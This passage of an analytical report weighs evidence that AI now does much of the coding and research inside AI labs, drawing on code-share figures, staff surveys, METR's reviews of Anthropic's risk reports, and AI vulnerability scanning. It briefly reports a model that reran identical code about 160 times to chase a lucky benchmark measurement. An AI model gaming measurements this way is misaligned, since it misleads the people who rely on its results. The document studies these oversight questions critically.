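A common objection to this kind of evidence is that a lab's engineers use the model for free. Suppose a task would cost a customer $100 in tokens and save half an hour of an engineer's time, worth $60. A customer who watches the bill would have the engineer do it by hand. An engineer at the lab would give it to the model, and the lab has no reason to object if the computing costs it only $30. The model would therefore write a larger share of the lab's code than of its customers' code, even if the model and the work were the same.

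The lab does pay for that computing, though, and perhaps more than it seems to. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that Anthropic took in $2.08 of revenue for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter to June 2026. If customers are waiting for capacity, each dollar of computing diverted to staff costs the company roughly two dollars in lost sales. This estimate is rough because an extra dollar of computing may earn less than the average. Still, when chips are scarce, managers who let their staff use the model heavily presumably think the work is worth more than the lost sales. The objection is therefore stronger against any single use of the model than against a company's decision to keep paying for all that use.

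Factors other than price also raise the share inside a lab. Redwood Research notes that staff may use the model as much as they can to learn how to work with it or to test it before customers do. Managers may also demand heavy use, as Meta's do. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one reason to pad the count but leaves the others.

### Ninety per cent of the lines, 40 per cent more features

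A hypothetical software team has 1,000 working hours a month and, in 2024, ships ten features a month. Each feature has 1,000 lines of code and takes 100 hours: 40 to write the code and 60 to decide what to build, then review, test and release it. The team then adopts a model that cuts the writing to 5 hours, so each feature takes 65. It now ships 14 features a month, which takes 910 hours, and spends the other 90 on dashboards and old clean-up jobs that it previously never got to.

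The model writes more lines per feature than the engineers did. The 14 features now have 2,000 lines each, or 28,000 in total, and the side jobs add another 52,000. The model writes 72,000 of these 80,000 lines, and engineers and other tools write the rest. The team can truthfully report that AI writes 90% of its code and that each engineer merges eight times as much code as before, but it ships only 40% more features.

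Even if a model wrote code instantly, this team could not finish more than 16 features a month, because each feature would still take 60 hours of other work. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, the principle that the steps that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole process. Anthropic cites the law in its June document and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck at the company.

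Now suppose the model also halves those 60 hours. Each feature then takes 35 hours, and the team ships 28 a month, nearly three times as many as in 2024. The team could still merge 80,000 lines, with the model writing 90% of them. The same two published figures therefore fit both a modest gain and a very large one, and an outsider would need to know about the rest of the job to tell them apart.

Two studies from 2026 looked at AI coding outside the labs. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, but developers can reach such a target by doing more work or by splitting the same work into smaller pieces, and the count doesn't show which they did. The share of changes the firm later reversed did not rise,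 which suggests that the developers weren't simply pushing through bad code to meet the order, though a bad change can also survive because nobody depends on it.

The other study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match either. At the top of that range, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release as before. A lab whose staff are unusually good with its model may turn more of its extra code into finished products, but an eightfold rise in code would probably still bring a much smaller rise in finished work.

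Lorica reports that Anthropic's annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to over $6.6 million within twelve months. This increase is better evidence of demand for Claude than of how fast Anthropic's engineers work, because a company can sell the same software to five times as many customers without writing more code.

### Strain on the machinery

A large increase in code has side effects, and some of these are harder to fabricate than a percentage. Anthropic reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold and that source control, the system that stores every version of the code and combines people's changes, became its biggest development bottleneck. The company moved to its own version control system in five months. In September 2026 it also reported that its automated testing system could not keep up with a 25-fold rise in jobs.

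These accounts deserve more weight than the share of code written by AI. Replacing a core system is expensive, and a company without the traffic would have no reason to do it. The engineers who did the work know whether the story is true, and they could contradict it after changing employers. A company also has little reason to invent a story about its own tools breaking down, since that is slightly embarrassing to admit.

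However, they are evidence of volume, not quality. Bad code needs at least as many test runs as good code, and often more, because a draft that fails three times before it passes needs four runs instead of one. If the two figures cover similar periods, test jobs grew two and a half times as fast as merges. Engineers may now test each change more thoroughly, or the model may need more attempts. Company-wide totals also grow when a company hires, so if the number of engineers had doubled, a tenfold rise in merges would be only a fivefold rise per engineer.

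Companies that don't build leading models report similar strain. The payments company Stripe runs about 50,000 builds a week, each of which assembles and tests its software, and says the number is rising as its engineers adopt AI. LeadDev's *We halved our continuous integration pipeline* (2026) describes a team that made its automated tests 64% faster but lost the gain within months to more tests, more merges and AI-assisted development. GitHub received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. Anthropic says GitHub was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the earlier rate. Because the amount of code is growing rapidly nearly everywhere, its growth at one lab is poor evidence that the lab's model is better than the others.

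Outsiders can check some of Claude Code's activity on GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 4.5% of all public commits there, or 2.6 million a week. Most of these come from people outside Anthropic, who chose the tool over its rivals and in many cases pay for it. Their use is better evidence of whether Claude is useful than Anthropic's own use, although the number of commits doesn't measure their quality.

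Giving the model work where mistakes do harm is more revealing. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude has been the first responder for several months when the company's testing and release system fails. Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one, typically within 15 minutes. In the post's example, Claude traced some missing tests to a setting that somebody had switched on that morning and judged that it could safely be switched off again. An engineer then asked a colleague to do so, and Claude confirmed that the tests had returned. People kept control of the change, which limits what the example can prove, but a model that often misdiagnosed failures would waste engineers' time when they had least to spare.

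### A number in a securities filing

The code figures matter to investors because of how Anthropic plans to use Claude. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the registration statement (form S-1) that the core business plan depends on "closing the loop", in which each Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic has had investors in mind for some time. It announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of the statement (Anthropic, 2026), and the document with the 80% figure appeared within days.

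A lab that misstates its AI's share of code in a registration statement risks a penalty that it would not face for misstating it in an interview. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement, when it took effect, was untrue about a material fact (one that a reasonable investor would consider important) or left out a fact that readers needed in order not to be misled. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the statement, the directors, and the banks that underwrite the sale. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence, even for an honest mistake. An auditor is liable only for the parts it certified, which normally include the accounts but not the code figures.

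Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposes that the company sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion. Investors can recover only losses caused by the misstatement, but even a small fraction of that amount would be a painful loss. The amendment, which had not yet taken effect, also states that the SEC has not judged the accuracy of its contents. The pressure to be accurate therefore comes from the threat of lawsuits afterwards, since no official checks the code records beforehand.

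People can be sued over the registration statement, which makes an outright false figure much less likely there than in the interview of autumn 2025, when Amodei could claim 90% and qualify it a moment later. Redwood Research already believed specific and precise statements in Anthropic's system cards because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there, and legal liability is a strong mechanism of this kind. But liability cannot make a number precise. The June document defines its share and warns about its volume figure, while the registration statement leaves "contribution" undefined, so its claim would be true in a wider range of situations. Montoro notes that the registration statement also cautions that several of the company's operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them.

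The penalty for false claims does not apply to a true number that reveals little about a model's strength. Suppose that 30 of 100 labs have strong models, and that all 30 could truthfully report that AI writes 90% of their code. Of the 70 labs with weaker models, 56 could truthfully report the same, because their engineers check every AI draft and still save time. The other 14 would have to lie. Even if liability deters all 14 from lying, investors can be only slightly more confident that a lab reporting 90% has a strong model, because the chance rises from 30% to 35% (30 out of 86).

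The rule against misleading omissions closes part of this gap. A company would take a serious legal risk if it presented 45 times the code as 45 times the productivity while its own staff estimated a far smaller gain. But TecStudio, not Anthropic, equated the two. Montoro reports that Anthropic offers the figure as proof that Claude amplifies its employees' work, a claim that would also be true of the imaginary team with 40% more features.

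Liability for false statements would make labs' claims more credible if labs had to report figures that a lab with a weak model could not truthfully match. They could report, for example, the share of code changes that go into live products without a person reading them first, and the number of outages those changes cause. A lab with a mediocre model could either keep that share low or raise it and have more outages. It could report a high share and few outages only by lying, and its investors could then sue.

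## How far can staff surveys and the model's own ratings be trusted?

Counting code cannot show how much faster the work goes, so in 2025 Anthropic also surveyed its engineers and researchers on how much Claude helped them. Later surveys also asked whether Claude could replace a junior colleague, and the company cited low estimates of Claude's ability as evidence that the model was safe. Outsiders therefore have to allow for staff either exaggerating or understating what the model can do.

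### What 132 colleagues reported

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published in December 2025, reports an August survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive. They recalled figures of 28% and 20% for a year earlier. About one in seven said they had more than doubled their productivity. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

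Anthropic was open about the survey's weaknesses. It got 68 of the answers by posting in internal chat channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly, of whom 143 never replied. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. If the 64 who replied had gained 50% and the 143 who didn't had gained only 20%, the average for the whole group would have been 29%. The answers were not anonymous, and all the respondents worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

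The 50% gain also includes work that nobody would otherwise have done. Staff estimated that this made up 27% of what they did with Claude, or about 16% of all their work. If that 16% also applies to output, an engineer producing 1.5 times as much as before was producing only about 1.26 times as much of the work they would have done anyway. The rest was dashboards, extra tests, documentation and small repairs, which were useful but not a high enough priority to do by hand.

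### Feeling faster

A randomised trial that METR published in July 2025 gives reason to doubt that people can judge their own speed. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

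The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed may be more likely to persist. They thought the tools cut their time by 20%, which would mean working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which means working at 0.84 times their usual speed. They therefore overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of that size when they reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, the true gain was about 2.7-fold. The same factor may not apply to other people and better tools, but an error this large is clearly possible.

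Anthropic's own report pointed out that AI had slowed people down in the trial on the sort of task its staff said they kept for themselves, such as work in large codebases that depends on unwritten knowledge. That could explain why AI helped Anthropic's engineers and slowed METR's developers, but it does not explain how the engineers would know how much it helped.

METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. In a February 2026 progress report, it estimated a time saving instead of a slowdown (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no saving. METR considered the results unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted its help.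 In an extreme case, AI could halve the time for half of all tasks, but the trial would find no benefit if developers submitted only the other half, where AI made no difference.

As AI tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, so trials that compare work with and without the tools will get harder to run, while staff surveys will stay easy.

### Sixteen answers and a floor of 50%

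In February 2026 Anthropic used staff opinion for a different purpose, to support a safety claim. Its Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers its models pose, argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The fear is that an AI able to do researchers' jobs could help develop weapons, or its own successors, too quickly for anyone to respond. Opus 4.6 had scored too high on most of Anthropic's automated tests for the company to use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

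METR examined this argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. It published its findings on 8 May as *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

One problem was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same option as one who put it at 45%. If all sixteen had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same reassuring result.

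The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening lines said the answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter precautions. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought the title and opening could make staff more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out, though it did not think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate. The table's wording might also lead staff to understate what the model could do.

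Five of the sixteen still chose an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five individually and reported that they had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that one participant did not directly answer and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups. METR dropped this objection from the updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

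METR saw only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But the procedure can mislead even if everyone is honest. Suppose six people misread the question, and three answer too high and three too low. If the company goes back only to those with high answers, it will leave the low errors uncorrected, and the results will skew low.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had thought the model was ready, a random group of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time.

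Suppose an outsider thought there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 was past the threshold. A survey run this way would give the all-clear perhaps 95% of the time if the model was not past the threshold, but the wording and the follow-ups might still produce an all-clear half the time if it was. An all-clear would therefore lower the outsider's estimate only to about 5.5%.

METR also objected to what Anthropic inferred from the survey, because progress might speed up enormously without AI fully automating research. AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, but wanted to see an argument for this, which Anthropic had not given.

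METR was reassured largely by evidence from outside Anthropic. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without this evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. This is a serious problem for models that a lab keeps to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because outsiders don't have months of public use to draw on.

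METR proposed remedies that would take little effort. Anthropic could add a survey option such as "below 1%", or let people enter any percentage. It could survey more staff, word the questions neutrally, and state what access each person had to the model and for how long. METR also suggested tracking figures that might show a speed-up earlier, such as how efficiently new training methods use computing power and how much the company spends on research.

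Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of METR's review because the review process was still a pilot, and a non-disclosure agreement also let it redact sensitive information. Anthropic redacted nothing and did not use the veto. METR was free to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, which made a veto less attractive because people would have wondered why no review appeared. Readers can give this review extra weight because Anthropic could have suppressed it, but a favourable review published on the same terms would call for more caution.

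### When weakness is good news

Anthropic asked 18 people similar questions about Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its harness. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened before, but this time it didn't. This improved the method, because readers could see the inconvenient answers.

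The survey also mattered less to the conclusion. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below its threshold mainly because staff had used the model heavily in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made this judgment by talking with employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to show to outsiders.

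Here the lab cites its own use to show that the model can't do something, so the concern is that it may understate the model's ability rather than exaggerate it. A lab selling a coding tool benefits from stories of engineers who now do the work of four, but if it is arguing that the tool is not yet dangerous, it benefits from stories about the tool's mistakes. In one session described in the system card, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user caught four factual errors. In another, it had finished speeding up a program but ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to try to get a lucky measurement.

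People normally believe a company that admits its product's faults, since the admission costs it sales. That reason is weaker when the faults support the company's safety case. Anthropic's examples of faults are probably true, but readers can't tell how typical they are. Anthropic had Claude search for them in internal complaints, which naturally contain failures, and staff then checked them.

Another of Anthropic's arguments has the same problem. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. The company investigated only these positive claims, as it acknowledges, and did not look for contributions that staff had missed.

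Staff may overstate how much the model speeds up their own work and understate how close it is to doing a colleague's job. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different questions. They can also affect the same safety argument differently, since exaggerating the speedup would make the model look more dangerous.

### Four times as much of what?

The best-known figure in that system card comes from a survey of technical staff about their uplift, the gain in speed or output from using Mythos Preview rather than no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four. The geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, and very large answers affect it less than they affect the ordinary mean. For answers of 2, 2, 4 and 16, the ordinary mean is 6 and the geometric mean is 4.

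Anthropic has used the fourfold uplift its staff reported to support two different messages. In April it cited the survey to reassure readers. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, and Anthropic estimated that this uplift would produce less than a doubling. In June, in *When AI builds itself*, it cited what appears to be the same survey, a March poll of 130 researchers, to show how much AI was accelerating its work. It explained that the question covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, and it expected the true uplift in March to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

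Anthropic had given almost no details of the survey in the April system card. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt sets out four things that "productivity uplift" could mean:

- Serial labour acceleration of four means the company would be just as well off if everybody worked four times as fast at everything, meetings included, but had no AI.
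- Parallel labour acceleration of four means it would be just as well off with four times as many similar employees and no AI. This is worth much less, since a crowd can't do in one day what one person must do in four successive steps.
- Current work acceleration is how much longer last week's actual work would have taken without AI.
- The fraction of work done by AI includes measures such as code share, and it is hard to convert into any of the others.

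The size of the reported gain depends heavily on how it is defined. Suppose a researcher works a 40-hour week with AI. She spends 30 hours on experiments that would otherwise take 50, and 10 hours on charts and small tools that would otherwise take 110. Without AI, all of this would take 160 hours, so she does it four times as fast. But she would never have spent 110 hours on the charts and tools. If they are worth only the 10 hours she gave them, her week was worth 60 hours of unaided work, and her serial acceleration is 1.5. Under the wording that Anthropic explained in June, she should leave them out and would report a gain of about 1.7 (50 hours divided by 30).

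Greenblatt estimated, with low confidence, that serial acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x. He thought that employees who had considered the question in some detail would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If he came to believe it was really 4x, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years.

He also calculated how much AI progress would speed up if AI assistance made people work four times as fast. In his formula, research goes *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 times as fast when people work *L* times as fast and have *C* times as much computing power for experiments. Quadrupling both would quadruple the pace. But AI assistance doesn't supply more chips, so *C* stays at 1 and research goes 4^0.55 times as fast, or a little over twice as fast.

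Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which don't grow just because researchers work faster. Overall progress would therefore be 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 times as fast as before, which he rounds to 1.75. With his own estimate of 1.55 in place of 4, it would be only about 1.18 times as fast.

The exponent for labour is itself a guess, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 at least somewhat plausible. Working through his formula with those values gives quite different answers:

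| Exponent for labour | Pace of progress if staff work 1.55 times as fast | Pace if staff work 4 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.18 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.24 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

People who agreed that Anthropic's staff worked four times as fast could still disagree about whether the company had reached its threshold. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace in this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold. That is well outside the range in the table and would need an exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt concluded that Anthropic might have a very different model of AI progress, which it should publish or show to outside reviewers. Or it might not believe that the survey measured serial acceleration, in which case it should say so.

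Anthropic had other reasons for thinking it was below the threshold. It tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. With Mythos Preview, scores rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the faster rise to human research, though it could not publish the details. It added that any help from AI must have come from earlier models, so even a rise driven by AI would not be evidence that Mythos Preview had reached the threshold. Greenblatt thought this last argument was backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger model should speed it up more.

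He would like outsiders to run the surveys, and he cares more about hearing from employees who understand the definitions than about getting an unbiased sample. Surveying those employees would avoid a lot of confusion. But they probably discuss the definitions with one another, so twenty of their answers may contain much less information than twenty independent ones.

### When Claude does the marking

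Anthropic also uses Claude to judge Claude's work. It reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks in Claude Code reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if a Claude judge decides that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. This method doesn't rely on survey answers, which employees might slant in their employer's favor. But if an engineer stops replying and fixes the code by hand, the judge may wrongly count the session as a success.

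To test Claude's research judgment, Anthropic took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had started on a detour, showed models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

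The researchers were at a disadvantage because Anthropic had picked moments where they went wrong. The company acknowledges this and does not present the test as a fair comparison between people and models. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in that set, which suggests that it did not simply favour Claude.

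Together the two sets give a rough idea of how the model might do in a fairer comparison. If researchers went astray at half of all such moments, and the 20% also applied to Mythos Preview, the model would have the better suggestion about 42% of the time. It would have the better suggestion more often than not only if researchers went astray at more than two-thirds of them. But nobody followed the model's suggestions to see where they led, and the judge knew that the researcher's choice had turned out badly, which makes almost any alternative look attractive. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, since both models had this same advantage.

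In September 2026 Anthropic began using its models' ratings to describe the whole company's research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes figures that labs could publish, including how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's models estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that the figure had been 1% in March, that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work, and that it was not fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

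Claude's ratings may overstate how much of the work it led. Suppose they correctly identify 90% of the work Claude led but also credit it with 10% of the work people led. If Claude's true share were 20%, the ratings would put it at 26%.

The March figure partly guards against that. If the true share had been 1%, the same rater would have reported about 11%, not the 1% it did report. If Anthropic used the same rater and standard in both months, the rater cannot have miscredited more than about 1% of the human-led work to Claude in March. At that error rate, Claude must really have led at least a quarter of the work in August.

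But the error rate may have risen. In March people led nearly everything, so most cases were easy to rate. By August a typical piece of research might involve forty messages between a researcher and Claude, and two careful people could disagree about whether the researcher or Claude had led it. The comparison would also fail if Anthropic had switched between March and August to a newer rater that gave Claude more credit for the same work.

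### Just under two

Anthropic addressed the doubling threshold in its next Risk Report, in August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

METR also read a private version of the report, which was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the company had exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

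Both phrases are accurate for 1.97, but only "less than two" suggests that the threshold is still far off. This is better evidence of understatement than anything in the staff surveys, because the company was less certain in private than in public. The understatement was only in emphasis, though, and it didn't last long. Brinsa notes that in September Amodei, the company's chief executive, urged AI developers to slow down because their models were doing more and more of the work on their successors.

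METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The same day, METR published its own assessment of the speed-up, which AP (2026) summarised as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier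 figures were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Anthropic's threshold covers only the acceleration that AI causes, and METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the total acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. At the same 80% share, AI alone would then make progress about 1.2 to 2.6 times as fast.

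Greenblatt's central formula gives a pace of 1.7 when staff work a little under four times as fast, which is close to the speedup Anthropic's researchers reported in March. Their answers therefore look less far-fetched than they did in the spring. But this doesn't show that they were right at the time, because the company had better models by October and benchmark scores are only one measure of progress.

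Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to monitor figures such as the 26%. These evaluators could run their own anonymous staff survey that accepts any percentage as an answer. They could also have people rate a random sample of the research that Claude has rated. With a sample of 200, an estimate of 26% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, small enough to distinguish a true share of about a quarter from one of about a tenth.

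## What happens when companies search their own code for flaws with AI?

People can usually settle whether a security flaw is real by attacking the program, whereas two careful people may disagree about whether Claude led a piece of research. A search for flaws is therefore a better test of a model than a staff survey. Over the past year, many companies have used AI to search their own software for flaws, some with models they built themselves and others with another company's model.

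When a lab announces that its AI found 500 flaws in its own products, it makes the AI look good but the products look bad. A firm that announces similar results using another company's model also makes its products look bad, but it doesn't promote an AI of its own. It may have other reasons to publish, such as selling security products or staying on good terms with the lab that gave it early access.

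### Labs that build their own models

OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent that searches a company's code for weaknesses, tries to trigger each one in an isolated environment, and proposes a repair for people to review. OpenAI built it on GPT-5, now an old model, and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. When OpenAI announced Aardvark, the agent had been running on the company's internal code for several months and had found "meaningful vulnerabilities". OpenAI didn't say how many it found, how serious they were, or how many of its alarms were false. Almost any scanner will find something meaningful in a large company's code, so the statement barely helps readers distinguish a strong tool from a weak one.

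The one test result in the announcement is that Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of benchmark repositories. This figure, called recall, doesn't count false alarms. If Aardvark raised 1,000 alarms to find 92 of 100 flaws, engineers would have to dismiss 908 false alarms. Known flaws can also be easier to find than new ones, because the model may have seen descriptions of them in training.

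Google has disclosed more about PageBreak, an agent that its security team built to attack the company's own web applications. *Googleův PageBreak našel stovky chyb. Každou musel nejdřív dokázat* (Česáková, 2026) reports that Google began a pilot in November 2025, made PageBreak a regular internal tool in January 2026, and has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws with it. Such a flaw lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser as if it came from the site, which may allow the attacker to steal data or act as the logged-in user.

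PageBreak's count is believable because of how Google checks the findings. The agent only proposes an attack, and a separate validator, which AI did not write, tries it on a running application. For cross-site scripting, the validator inserts JavaScript and checks whether the browser runs it. Google reports almost no false alarms for the kinds of flaw it checks this way. Anthropic's tests of research judgment relied on one Claude to mark another, whereas here the result depends on whether the code ran. But the false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many flaws the agent missed, and Google published neither a full list of the affected applications nor a detailed breakdown by severity.

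何 (2026), in *Google 推 AI 系統 PageBreak 自動揪自家應用程式安全漏洞*, adds that PageBreak found only two flaws in applications built on Google's "high-assurance" web framework. To judge how much safer the framework is, we would need to know how many applications used it. Still, the same agent can evidently find hundreds of flaws in some code and almost none in other code, so the number it finds depends partly on the software. Google also says that PageBreak depends on the company's single code repository and its large internal scanning system, which a small start-up could hardly copy, so a customer with the same model might get much poorer results.

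Chrome is a harder test because attackers, outside researchers and Google's own tools have been searching it for flaws for years. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a post by the browser's security team, reports that Chrome 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major releases combined. Early in the year, the team had built a harness that used Gemini, Google's own model, to search the whole codebase. One flaw it found had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let an attacker who had already taken over one part of the browser read files on the user's computer.

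It is unclear how much of the increase is due to Gemini. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* attributes the 1,072 fixes to the Gemini harness, but Google's post doesn't give the share that AI found. The team extended the harness to work with other models, including open-weight ones, which anyone can download. By March, outsiders had also sent in more bug reports than in all of 2025. AI now drafts fixes for most vulnerabilities too, so the team may simply be fixing known bugs faster. Google still considers fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program many unusual inputs, especially good at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code. The count is strong evidence that AI has improved the whole process of securing Chrome, but weaker evidence about any one model.

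According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed even more flaws, over 1,400 in October 2026 alone. That was more than in any earlier full year, and the company credited language models for the volume. Microsoft had warned by May that its batches of patches would keep growing for some time. The October figure supports the claim that AI finds many real flaws, but it doesn't show whose AI found them. Microsoft builds its own models and, as a Glasswing partner, could also use Claude Mythos Preview, and monthly patch totals usually include flaws that outsiders reported.

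Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing covered its partners' software and more than 1,000 open-source projects, but reported no results from scanning Anthropic's own code with Mythos Preview. Some of those open-source projects do support Anthropic's infrastructure, and the company promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. Its review of past incidents on claude.ai did cover its own code, but only known failures. Like Aardvark's 92%, the result of that review measures what the tool would have caught, but doesn't include how many false alarms engineers would have had to read.

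### Firms that borrowed a model

About 50 organisations had used Mythos Preview by the time of the update. Anthropic reported that most had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and that together they had found more than ten thousand. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Only some of these partners have published details, and firms with a striking result have more reason to do so. Even if the model were ordinary and only one partner in ten got lucky, five of the 50 would have a striking result to publish. Anthropic's statement about *most* partners is therefore more useful than any single success, because luck would not explain hundreds of serious flaws at most of the firms. But Anthropic doesn't say in the update how many of the ten thousand flaws anyone had confirmed.

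Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The fixes are stronger evidence than the findings alone, because engineers seldom change a browser to remove a flaw they don't think is real.

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for millions of websites and applications, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) describes the work in detail but doesn't give the total number of bugs found. Four days after it was published, Anthropic reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity, and that Cloudflare's team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Neither company published the rate.

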